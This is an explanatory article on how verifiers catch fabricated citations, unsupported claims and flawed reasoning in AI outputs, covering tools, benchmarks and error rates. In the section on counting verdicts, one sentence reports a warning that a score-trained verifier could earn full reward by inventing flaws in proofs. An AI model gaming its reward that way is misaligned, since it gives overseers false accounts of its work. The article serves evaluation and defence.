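# How verifiers detect fabricated citations, unsupported claims and unjustified computation in AI outputs

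## What makes a model's output fabricated or unjustified?

A verifier is a procedure that takes something a model has written and accepts it, rejects it or declines to judge it. The model that wrote it is called the solver, whether the output is a single number, a proof or a long report with references. A verifier may have several parts, such as a search in a library database, a program that redoes arithmetic, and a second language model. A language model that gives a verdict inside a verifier is called a judge. In *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), a solver proposes an answer, and specialised judges then examine separate pieces of it, some checking only calculations and others only citations.

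"Hallucination", the common word for plausible but false output, is too broad to test for, but three narrower faults are easier to identify. A fabricated citation is a reference to a work or result that does not exist. An unsupported claim is a statement that the source or evidence offered for it does not establish, whether or not the statement is true. An unjustified computation is a calculation or derived step that does not follow from the stated premises, even if its result is right. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered four large collections of scientific papers in 2025.

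### A right answer with a bad argument

Suppose the task is to find the largest real number x for which x² = 5x, and a solver writes the following.

> Dividing both sides by x gives x = 5. By the Varga–Lindqvist cancellation theorem (1962), an equation of this form has exactly one real solution. The answer is 5.

The answer is correct. Moving everything to one side gives x² − 5x = 0, which factors as x(x − 5) = 0. A product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so the solutions are 0 and 5, and 5 is the larger.

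The argument divides by x, which is legitimate only if x is not zero, and the solver neither states that condition nor shows that it holds. The condition is a hidden premise, an assumption that a step needs but that nobody has stated or established earlier. The theorem is a worse problem, because no theorem of that name exists. The sentence that relies on it is also false, because the equation has a second solution, 0.

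A check of the final answer misses all of this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. A program or a model extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Here the program extracts 5, which matches the reference answer, so the solution passes. The comparison ignores the reasoning, so nonsense ending in "5" would pass too. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the correct answer through flawed logic or fortunate errors.

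Dividing by x without justification matters even when the answer is right, though perhaps not to someone who already has the answer key and wants only the number. If the 5 were −5, the equation x² = −5x would have the solutions 0 and −5, so the largest would be 0, but the solver's method would give −5. More generally, the solutions of x² = ax are 0 and a. Dividing by x always gives a, which is the largest solution only when a is zero or positive, so the solver was right only because 5 is positive.

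A reader without an answer key can judge only the argument, which reads the same whether a is 5 or −5, so this reader needs a verifier. Many tasks, such as proofs, have no answer key because they do not end in a number that a program could compare. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions from its collection of proof problems because a model can guess the answers, and matching a final answer cannot determine whether a proof is valid.

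### Truth and justification

A statement is true if it matches the facts, and justified if what the writer has offered in its favour supports it. A statement can have either property without the other, but the two often go together, so it is easy to treat one as a proxy for the other.

"The largest solution is 5" is true, but the solver's argument does not justify it. The argument divides by x, which assumes that x ≠ 0. That assumption is also true, since x here is the largest solution, 5, but the solver never justified it. The solver could have justified the division without changing the answer by adding one sentence: 5 satisfies the equation, so the largest solution is at least 5 and therefore not zero.

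A source can also support a false claim. Suppose a misprint in a textbook's worked solution to x² = 5x gives "the only real solution is 5". A solver that repeats this and cites the page has made a false claim that its source supports. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a passage P supports a statement s by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately don't judge whether s is true, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. This spares a verifier from having to establish the truth of each statement, but a report can pass the test on every line and still repeat its sources' errors.

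### The evidence each fault requires

To check whether a citation is fabricated, a verifier needs to look for a bibliographic record, which is an entry in a catalogue or database showing that a work with this title and these authors exists. A search for the Varga–Lindqvist theorem would find nothing, although an empty search is weaker evidence than a successful one because no database holds everything. A record is not always enough. If the solver had cited "Theorem 7.3" of a real algebra textbook whose seventh chapter contains only two theorems, the book's record would be correct but the theorem would not exist, and the verifier would have to check the book itself to find that out.

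Researchers disagree on when a partly real reference counts as fabricated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a study of AI tools that write reference lists, treats a reference to a nonexistent paper and a reference to a real paper with corrupted details as distinct failures. *CiteAudit* (2026) uses a wider definition. It checks the title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year, and counts a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all the essential fields, so a real paper listed under the wrong authors could qualify. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) is stricter and requires the reference to contain verifiably fabricated information. A reference that only omits an author or a venue does not count if the rest is correct and a reader can identify the work. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a hybrid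 case called identifier hijacking, in which a working link leads to a real paper whose title and authors differ from those cited.

It makes sense to keep "fabricated" for works and results that do not exist and to treat wrong details about a real work as a separate error. A reader can still find a paper cited with the wrong year and see what it contains, but an invented theorem has no source to read.

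To detect an unsupported claim, a verifier needs the text of the source. Suppose the solver had cited a real textbook page for the claim that 5 is the only real solution, and the page contains the standard result that a quadratic equation has at most two real solutions. A search of the databases would find the book, so the citation would pass. But someone who had read the page would not affirm "according to this page, 5 is the only real solution", because "at most two" does not mean "one". The two checks differ enough that some verifiers attempt only one of them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a collection of test references for citation checkers, covers only bibliographic details, because checking a claim requires the full text. A claim that rests on a fabricated citation is also unsupported, at least by that citation, but a verifier can establish this without reading a source.

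Showing that a computation is unjustified takes both a list of its premises and a recalculation. In the example, the solver divides x² = 5x by x and loses the solution x = 0. Substituting the remaining solution, 5, back into the equation gives 25 on both sides. This kind of recalculation can expose a wrong number or a false solution introduced along the way, but not a lost solution. Solving the equation again by factoring does reveal the lost solution. Checking the premises also reveals it, because before dividing, the solver has established only that x is real and that x² = 5x, and neither fact rules out zero. Saldivar and Slivinski's rules cover this case by forbidding a computation from dividing by a quantity without establishing that it is nonzero. Their verifier first rewrites the answer as a series of explicit steps, which is meant to expose such assumptions.

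Convention partly determines how much justification is enough. Every written argument leaves something out, and a verifier that demanded a reason for every detail would reject most of mathematics. Kong and colleagues have their experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole chain of reasoning, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or an added reason would fix. Shao and colleagues give half marks to a proof whose overall logic is sound but which omits details. Wang and colleagues count reliance on unjustified assumptions as an error, but let their annotators disregard minor slips that do not affect the final answer. Under these rules, two careful annotators could disagree about the division by x. One added sentence repairs the step if the solver claims only that 5 is the largest solution, but nothing can repair it if the solver claims that 5 is the only solution.

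### Counting a verifier's verdicts

Verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. They pass faulty outputs (missed errors) and flag sound ones (false alarms). The counts below are made up for illustration and describe a verifier that has examined 200 outputs, 40 of which contain a fault.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 30 | 10 (missed errors) | 40 |
| Sound outputs | 16 (false alarms) | 144 | 160 |
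| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the verifier flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, 16 of 160, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, 30 of 46, or about 65%.

Precision behaves differently from the other two. The detection rate looks only at the top row of the table and the false alarm rate only at the second, so neither changes merely because faults become rarer. Precision mixes the rows. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

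precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the same verifier checks 1,000 outputs, of which only 20 are faulty. It flags 15 of the faulty outputs and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 15 of its 113 flags are now correct, about 13%, although its error rates are the same as before. Readers who see a tool's flags described as "65% precise" therefore need to know how common faults were in the test.

The detection rate also depends on whether faulty outputs that the verifier declines to judge are counted as misses or left out. Suppose the verifier had declined to judge 5 of the 10 faulty outputs that the table lists as passed. Counting those 5 as misses gives a detection rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%, while leaving them out gives 30 out of 35, or 86%. Kim and colleagues use one method for language models and the other for their own rule-based tool.

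The other choice is whether a verifier must flag an output for the right reason. The solution to x² = 5x has at least two faults, and a verifier that rejects it because of the invented theorem but accepts the division has caught the bad output and missed an error. It might also reject the solution for an arithmetic mistake that is not there. Shao and colleagues warned that a verifier trained only on scores could earn full reward for marking down a flawed proof while inventing the flaws. A verdict, like an answer, can be correct but unjustified. Kong and colleagues therefore score verifiers twice, once on the verdict and once on whether the stated reasons agree with those of human experts.

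The meaning of "false positive" depends on what a paper treats as the positive case. Kim and colleagues treat a hallucinated reference as the positive case, so a false positive is a false alarm, meaning a sound reference that the verifier flags. For Shao and colleagues, a false positive is a missed error, meaning an invalid proof that a model declares valid. Wang and colleagues use the term for a solution with a correct final answer and a flawed path, and they compute the rate as a share of all the solutions that passed the answer check. For the verifier in the table above, these usages give false positive rates of 10% (16 of 160), 25% (10 of 40) and 6.5% (10 of 154) respectively. Saldivar and Slivinski use the term both ways in one paper, first for sound control proofs that a verifier rejects and then for a wrong answer that it certifies. "False alarm" and "missed error" are clearer because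 they specify which mistake the verifier made.

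## How does a verifier tell that a citation is fabricated?

No search can show directly that a work does not exist, so a verifier looks for the record closest to the reference and infers fabrication if it finds none or if the two differ too much. Kim and colleagues give the example of "Attention Is All You Want", an altered version of the real title "Attention Is All You Need". If the reference gives the right authors, venue and year, then to catch the error the verifier must extract the title from the document intact, find the real paper and notice one changed word.

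### Extracting the reference

Many papers reach a verifier as PDF files, which record where text sits on the page but usually not where one reference ends and the next begins. *HALLUCITECHECKER* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes an open-source tool that finds the reference section and rejoins entries broken across lines or pages. A small neural network then gives each part of an entry one of 18 labels, such as title, author or date. Fixed rules work poorly for this labelling because citation styles vary and many entries leave fields out. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) still tries rules first and calls a language model only when they fail to find the main fields. A BibTeX file, the structured format in which many authors keep their references, makes both steps unnecessary, but reviewers rarely have one.

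A parsing mistake can make a sound reference look faulty. When Kim and colleagues converted a set of printed references into structured form, their parser dropped the last author from lists written "A, B, & C". Their tool then flagged sound references because of the missing names. It also flagged some faulty references for the missing name rather than their real error, so the bug raised both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. The bug was not visible in the overall scores, and the researchers found it by going through the errors one at a time.

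### Finding the nearest record

The verifier next searches one or more bibliographic databases. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published work. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are broad scholarly indexes, arXiv holds preprints, and DBLP covers computer science. CiteCheck tries arXiv first if the reference seems to come from there, then Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and falls back on a web search if none of them returns a good match. By default, HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of arXiv, DBLP and the ACL Anthology, a collection of papers on computational linguistics. It works offline because sending a manuscript under review to an outside service may breach confidentiality. This limits its coverage, so it finds no match for a real medical article outside those three collections.

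A database search can return nothing even when the cited paper exists. Databases take weeks or months to add new preprints, and searches can fail. During their tests, Kim and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar rejected their access key and that OpenAlex had begun to require a key early in 2026. A program that treats a refused request as an empty result can flag real citations as fabricated. Their tool, bibtex-updater, therefore treats a DOI as unregistered only if the central DOI service rejects it, and ignores errors from publishers' websites.

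When a search does return candidates, the verifier needs a measure of closeness. CiteCheck counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other, and computes

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer title).

Changing "Attention Is All You Need" to "Attention Is All You Want" takes four substitutions in 25 characters, so the titles' similarity is 84 out of 100. HalluCiteChecker uses a similar measure and accepts a match only at about 90 or above, so it would find no match for the altered title and flag it.

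The same tool could miss the fault in a longer title. If five characters change in a 60-character title, the similarity is still about 92. A stricter threshold would catch more of these faults, but it would also reject citations of real papers with a small error in the title. Omissions already lower the similarity a lot. If an author leaves a 25-character subtitle out of a 60-character title, it falls to 58.

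Sakai and colleagues match on titles because the other fields are less reliable. Authors' names get shortened to initials or "et al.", venues have several abbreviations, and many references have no identifier. However, a reference with a real title and the wrong authors will pass. To reduce this problem, bibtex-updater weights title similarity at 70% and author-list overlap at 30% when it ranks candidates.

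### Comparing the fields and deciding

Once the verifier has a candidate, it compares the remaining fields and has to separate errors from ordinary variation. For example, a paper may appear online one year and in print the next. Bibtex-updater recognises alternative names for 17 machine learning venues, so "NIPS" matches "NeurIPS", but journal abbreviations such as "Proc. Natl. Acad. Sci. U.S.A." scored below its matching threshold and caused many false alarms.

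CiteCheck gives this comparison to a language model. The model receives the reference and the retrieved record and scores their agreement from 0 to 10, so the check does not have to rely on the model's memory of whether the paper exists. A score of at least 7.25 is labelled "exact". A score from 1.25 up to 7.25 is labelled "minor" (a real work with some wrong details), and anything lower is labelled "major" (no real work that the reference could plausibly mean). Khajavi and colleagues chose the two thresholds on 190 labelled references and kept them fixed for the final test. A second model call reviews cases in which a link leads to a real paper whose title differs greatly from the one in the reference, a pattern that Ansari calls identifier hijacking.

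If the search finds nothing usable, the verifier can flag the reference or decline to judge it. Bibtex-updater declined to judge 154 of the 1,119 references in its main test. If those count as passed, it detected 82.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the sound ones. Among the references it judged, it detected 99.2% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the sound ones. So nearly all the faulty references it missed were ones it had declined to judge, which a person could still check.

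### HALLMARK's errors and results

Kim and colleagues built the HALLMARK benchmark to show which errors each kind of verifier misses. Its core contains 2,526 BibTeX entries, 1,036 sound and 1,490 faulty. Nearly all the sound entries come from DBLP and describe papers at five large machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the faulty entries by changing fields in real records. They also had language models invent references, wrote some by hand to evade detection, and collected 108 faulty entries from published papers.

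The faulty entries fall into 14 types, which the researchers sorted into three tiers by the effort a person would need to expose them.

| Tier | Error types | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Unregistered DOI; invented venue; placeholder authors such as "John Doe"; year in the future | Make one check |
| Medium | Real authors with an invented title; wrong venue; another paper's authors; preprint cited as published; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; authors missing from the list | Compare several fields |
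| Hard | Title wrong by one or two words; wholly invented but realistic work; preprint with the wrong venue and year | Search several sources or read very closely |

Each entry also includes the correct answers to six sub-tests: whether the DOI resolves, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is real and correct, the required fields are present, and the databases agree. "Attention Is All You Want" fails only the tests for title and database agreement. A verifier that accepts it has evidently not checked the title against a record.

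The main comparison uses 606 faulty and 513 sound entries. "From memory" means that the model saw only the reference and could not search.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
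| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools | 99.0% | 3.7% |

DOI lookup misses most errors because a faulty reference may carry a genuine DOI or none at all. A high detection rate can mean little if the verifier also flags many sound references. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detect almost the same share of faulty references, but DeepSeek also flags seven in ten sound ones. Four small Qwen3 models detect about 98% of faulty references but also flag at least 94% of sound ones, so they barely distinguish the two. False alarms matter even more in real papers, where fabricated references are rare.

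The last row of the table describes a cascade in which bibtex-updater decided 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five tool calls for each. Sonnet classified 151 of them as faulty and 2 as sound, and left 84 undecided, which the researchers counted as flagged. They treat the cascade's result as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, whose sub-tests partly mirror the tool's checks. On a second set of 831 entries, the cascade's detection rate stayed at 99.0% and its false alarm rate rose to 5.8%.

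An audit of the benchmark found 52 real papers that the researchers had wrongly labelled as hallucinated. The tool, bibtex-updater, had accepted 40 of them, which suggests that it was not merely reproducing the benchmark's labels. When three language models later judged the same 52 papers, their majority vote was right on only about a third. Proving that a reference is fake is hard even for people building a benchmark of fakes. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to invent references, about 12% of the results were close to a real paper, and they had to filter those out.

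The percentages can also change over time and with the wording of the prompt. Between May and September 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate rose from 78.1% to 91.6% and its false alarm rate from 12.7% to 16.1%, although the model name, prompt and entries stayed the same. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the service behind the model name. On a sample of 150 entries, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false alarm rate from 58.0% to 21.2%. The ranking of the four models in that prompt experiment hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

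The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a trial of 100 entries. Working from memory, and with enough room to finish its answer, each detected between 63% and 70% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged at most one of the 30 sound ones. The trial was too small to rank the models, but it places them among the cautious verifiers, which miss more errors and rarely flag a real paper.

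### Swapped authors and nearly right titles

Swapped authors and near-miss titles were the hardest types of fabrication to detect for models working from memory. The median model detected 52% of the swapped author lists and 67% of the near-miss titles, compared with at least 81% of every other main type. GPT-5.1 detected every invented venue and every list of placeholder authors, but only 44.8% of the swapped lists and 57.7% of the near-miss titles.

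When a citation pairs a real title with the names from another paper in the same field, the title, the people and the venue all exist, so only somebody who remembers who wrote the paper can spot the error. A wholly invented work is easier for a model to detect, even though a person would have to search hard to rule it out. GPT-5.1 flagged 93.4% of invented works, apparently because they were unfamiliar. But unfamiliarity is an imprecise test, and the model also flagged 41.1% of the real papers.

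Some errors that are hard to spot from a reference alone are easy to catch with a database, and vice versa. Comparing a reference with its record immediately exposes a wrong author, and bibtex-updater caught 98.5% of swapped author lists and 88.5% of near-miss titles. It caught far fewer invented venues (43.6%), wrong venues (44.7%) and incomplete author lists (21.9%), and often abstained on them. Bibliographic databases do not reliably distinguish a paper's conference publication from its preprint.

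The two methods should therefore complement each other, but combining them is not straightforward. When Kim and colleagues ran bibtex-updater on every entry and added its findings to GPT-5.1's prompt, the false-alarm rate fell from 41.1% to 14.4%. But GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8% of the swapped author lists, because it tended to reject mismatches that the tool had correctly reported. The cascade avoids this by keeping the tool's firm verdicts and using the model only for the remaining entries.

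### Why database lookups raised false alarms

In HALLMARK, models wrongly flagged more real papers as fabricated when they could look papers up in databases. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate was already 41.1% without search and rose to 47.8% with it. The increase was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate in the May runs was 12.7% from memory and 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater.

Kim and colleagues blame the models' handling of failed searches. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing, even though each database lacks many real papers. To isolate this effect, the researchers removed the language model, searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title, and applied three fixed rules to the same results.

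| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Simple arithmetic gives much the same pattern. Suppose each of three databases independently lacks 35% of real papers. Flagging a citation when any database lacks the paper would wrongly flag 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, of real papers. Flagging it only when all three lack the paper would wrongly flag 0.35³, or about 4%. Real gaps are neither equal nor independent, so these figures are rough. For the rule that flags a paper missing from at least two databases, the same assumption predicts 28%, but the researchers measured 20%. Adding databases still tends to increase false flags under the first rule and reduce them under the second.

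The last rule checks only whether the title exists somewhere, so it accepts a real title with the wrong authors or venue, and it caught just a quarter of the faulty entries. A better rule flags a reference when no database has the work, or when a database has the work but its record contradicts the reference. Bibtex-updater follows roughly this rule.

Khajavi and colleagues tested three language models on physics references with and without web search, and search improved the results of all three, including on the sound references. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for recognising exact references rose from 55.6 to 75.0 out of 100. This is compatible with the HALLMARK result if the effect of search depends on how a verifier uses it. One good match on the web is enough to show that a reference is real, but the models in HALLMARK often judged a reference fabricated because one match was missing. The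 collections also differ, and 85% of the physics references point to arXiv, where a search is likely to succeed.

### Papers newer than the model

A model working from memory can't recognize a paper published after its training data ended, so it may flag a real citation as fabricated. Kim and colleagues tested models on 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, along with 148 faulty references. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of real papers flagged, rose from 41.1% on older papers to 75.9% for GPT-5.1, from 10.0% to 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 14.6% to 76.3% for Llama 4 Maverick. The models also caught more of the faulty references, but only because they were flagging most references, real or faulty.

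The false alarm rates of two models held steady, at 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both have late training cutoffs, so they may have seen the papers in training. To check, the researchers gave each model the title and year of 150 recent papers and asked for the authors and venue. Opus could recall only 29% of the papers, yet it accepted 84% of those it could not recall. Its low false alarm rate therefore seems to come mostly from accepting unfamiliar papers. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for Sonnet, which accepted 87% of the papers it recalled and 50% of the others.

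A verifier can flag a citation because of its year alone. In another test, each of eleven models flagged at least 94% of the sound references to biomedical papers from 2026. The models gave the date as the reason for 89% of these false alarms, writing, for example, "2026 is in the future". When the papers dated from 2021 to 2023, eight of the eleven models flagged 18% or less of the sound ones. Including today's date in the prompt could prevent this mistake, though the verifier would still not recognise the papers.

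Reminding models that their knowledge has an end date was of limited help. When told to answer "uncertain" about papers that might be too recent, GPT-5.1 made no false alarms on the new papers it still judged, but it declined to judge 94% of all the new references and 53% of the old ones. Only Sonnet abstained selectively, on 49% of the new references and 9% of the old ones, and its false alarm rate on new papers fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. A database is a more natural remedy for papers a year or two old, but it may also lack a preprint from last week.

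### Three labels, and tools that people can download

HALLMARK's main scores combine invented works with real works wrongly described, while CiteCheck labels the two separately. Khajavi and colleagues started from 982 real physics references, left 356 unchanged, and used GPT-4o-mini to introduce minor errors into 300 and turn the other 326 into plausible references to nonexistent works. They scored each label by F1, which combines detection rate and precision and is high only if both are.

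CiteCheck assigned the right label to 88.9% of the 792 references in the final test. Its F1 was 98.3 for major errors, 81.7 for minor errors and 86.1 for exact references. The best language model without CiteCheck's procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 worked examples, labeled 83.2% correctly. Without search or examples, Sonnet labeled 70.1% correctly.

Wholly invented works are therefore easier to detect, at least in this test. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a difference is an error or an acceptable variation. The high score for major errors may partly reflect how the false references were made. One language model wrote them all, and it changed the title, authors, year and identifier together, so a comparison has many differences to find. The thresholds were also set using references made in the same way.

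Tools perform much worse on whole documents. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five public tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic. The problematic references included some with wrong authors, venues or DOIs and others to works that nobody could find.

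| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker looks only at titles and, unsurprisingly, raised the fewest false alarms and missed the most problems. Its false alarm rate was still 28%, more than five times bibtex-updater's rate on HALLMARK. Part of the gap is probably because HALLMARK supplies clean BibTeX entries, whereas these tools often had to extract references from PDFs. Badalova and Mayr list extraction errors and limited database coverage among the main practical problems, but do not measure how much each contributes. The exact order of the tools could easily change on another sample, because 26 of the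 33 problematic references were in a single document.

Some tools return no verdicts. Kim and colleagues tried to include the checker HaRC in their comparison, but Google Scholar blocked its searches, so it checked none of the 1,119 entries.

### Does a wrong venue make a citation fabricated?

Some faulty citations refer to a real work but get its details wrong, such as listing a NeurIPS paper under ICML, a different conference. Four of the 14 types of faulty citation in the HALLMARK benchmark are of this kind: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as published, an incomplete author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. They make up 139 of the 519 faulty entries in the benchmark's second public set.

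Kim and colleagues scored 20 verifier configurations on that set under different definitions of a hallucination. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. If all 14 types count as hallucinations, the cascade leads with 0.941 and bibtex-updater alone scores 0.738. Leaving out the four disputed types changes the rank of 12 configurations, but the cascade still leads, by 0.936 to 0.845. If flagging a disputed type counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater leads with 0.688 and the cascade drops to 0.668. The cascade's score falls more because it flagged 99.3% of the disputed entries, while bibtex-updater flagged 59.7%.

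Conferences do not agree on what counts as a hallucinated reference. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2026 instructions for ICML count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with even a loosely similar title. ICLR, another machine learning conference, grouped nonexistent documents with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". The Association for Computational Linguistics made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them. *CiteAudit*'s rule is stricter than any of these because it requires all the essential fields to match.

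The right definition of a fabricated citation depends on what happens after one is flagged. A copy editor wants to know about every wrong venue, since correcting one is quick. A conference that rejects papers over fabricated references should not reject a paper because its author mixed up a venue. CiteCheck's separate labels for minor and major errors would suit both, provided that readers know which label leads to a penalty.

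HALLMARK's division is open to dispute because its ten remaining types still include swapped authors and near-miss titles. A reader who searched for "Attention Is All You Want" would find the real paper immediately. Under ICML's instructions, a swapped author list is not a fabrication, and a title so close to a real one would not be either. Models find these two errors the hardest to catch from memory.

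## How does a verifier tell that a real source does not support a claim?

A reference can match its database record in every field and still not support the sentence that cites it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that reported vaccine efficacy of about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a real article in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The article was an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Because the efficacy figure was roughly right, checking only the figure, or only that the article existed, would have missed the error.

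A verifier typically splits the output into claims small enough to check one at a time and pairs each with its cited passage. It then judges whether the passage supports the claim and combines the verdicts into a score for the whole output.

### When a passage supports a claim

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. Verifiers usually apply a looser standard and ask whether a reasonable reader of the passage would accept the claim. This is close to Rashkin and colleagues' "According to P, s" test, where P is the passage and s is the claim. Suppose a source contains this invented sentence:

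> In a trial of 200 adults with mild hypertension, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg on average over 12 weeks.

| Claim that cites the sentence | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension. | Omits the amount | Supported |
| The drug lowers blood pressure in all adults with hypertension. | Drops the qualifier "mild" | Partly supported |
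| The drug lowered blood pressure by 18 mmHg in the trial. | Alters the number | Contradicted |
| The drug raised blood pressure in the trial. | Reverses the direction | Contradicted |
| The drug lowered blood pressure and prevented strokes. | Adds a second result | Partly supported |
| The drug does not work in severe hypertension. | Concerns other patients | Not addressed |

The top two claims each leave out a detail. Omitting the 8 mmHg weakens one claim, so the passage still supports it. The passage does not support the other, because omitting "mild" extends the claim to patients whom the trial did not include. Islam, Ellison and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Inconsistent Reasoning Attacks to Identify Weaknesses in Automatic Scientific Claim Verification Tools*. Cutting "positively" from "positively correlated" preserves support, but widening "white blood cells" to "blood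 cells" may not.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, instructs its judge to make these distinctions. The judge must keep every condition, date and denominator, and it rates a source "partial" if the source supports only one component of a claim. Different operating conditions do not count as a contradiction, so the last claim in the table is not addressed rather than contradicted.

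People and models often disagree about whether a source contradicts a claim or just fails to mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has language models write encyclopedia articles, found many such disagreements between its model judge and human experts. Its software now changes "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. The claim is unsupported in both cases, but a contradicted claim needs correcting, while one that the source doesn't mention may only need a better source.

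### Splitting the output and pairing claims with sources

Two later methods made Rashkin and colleagues' test practical at scale. FActScore (2023) broke biographies into short "atomic" facts and counted the share that Wikipedia supports, and MiniCheck (2024) trained small models to check support with little compute. Current verifiers keep this design but must also identify which source belongs to which claim.

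*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) pairs claims with citations using a program that reads a report's formatting. The program assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Models often cite this way, but the rule can also assign a source to a sentence it was never meant to support. *CompareDR* treats the links near a claim only as candidates, and its judge must decide which assertion each link belongs to before judging whether the source supports it.

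Splitting a text into separate claims can change what a claim means. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim that John Smith supports government regulations, without the context that says which ones. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposed regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false, even though this does not contradict the original sentence. The paper proposes restoring the missing context and checking whether the fact-checker's result changes. This is better than asking annotators whether a claim looks complete, because the gap in the Smith example only becomes visible once the search returns evidence about the wrong regulations.

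Splitting errors are also hard to see in a verifier's scores. In *GANDR* (2026), a system for checking legal answers, annotators labelled claims that the system had already split, so they had no chance to notice any claim the splitter had dropped. After a first round of judging, Jeong found that about 11% of the extracted "claims" were bare fragments of references, which the judge had marked as unsupported by default because they asserted nothing.

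### Combining the verdicts

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pair of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support, then reports the mean score and the share of pairs with full support. Both numbers are useful because reports with the same mean can differ in how well their claims are supported. A report with six fully supported pairs, two partially supported and two unsupported has a mean of 0.4, and so does one with four fully supported and six partially supported, but only the first contains claims with no support.

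*DeepTRACE* (2025) also counts the citations that a report could have made. In its worked example, a report makes seven citations, four of them accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The sources would have allowed ten accurate citations, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A model could raise its accuracy by citing only the safest claims, but its thoroughness would fall.

Whole answers score much worse than single statements. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues tested seven models on medical questions in 2025 and found that the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These figures are compatible because, if each statement independently has a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with five statements has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being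 fully supported.

### How often judges agree with people

Judges do well when they are given the passage and it is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge compared 70 clinical claims with verbatim quotes and rated each claim as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. It agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. Whenever the judge disagreed with an annotator, the judge's rating was stricter.

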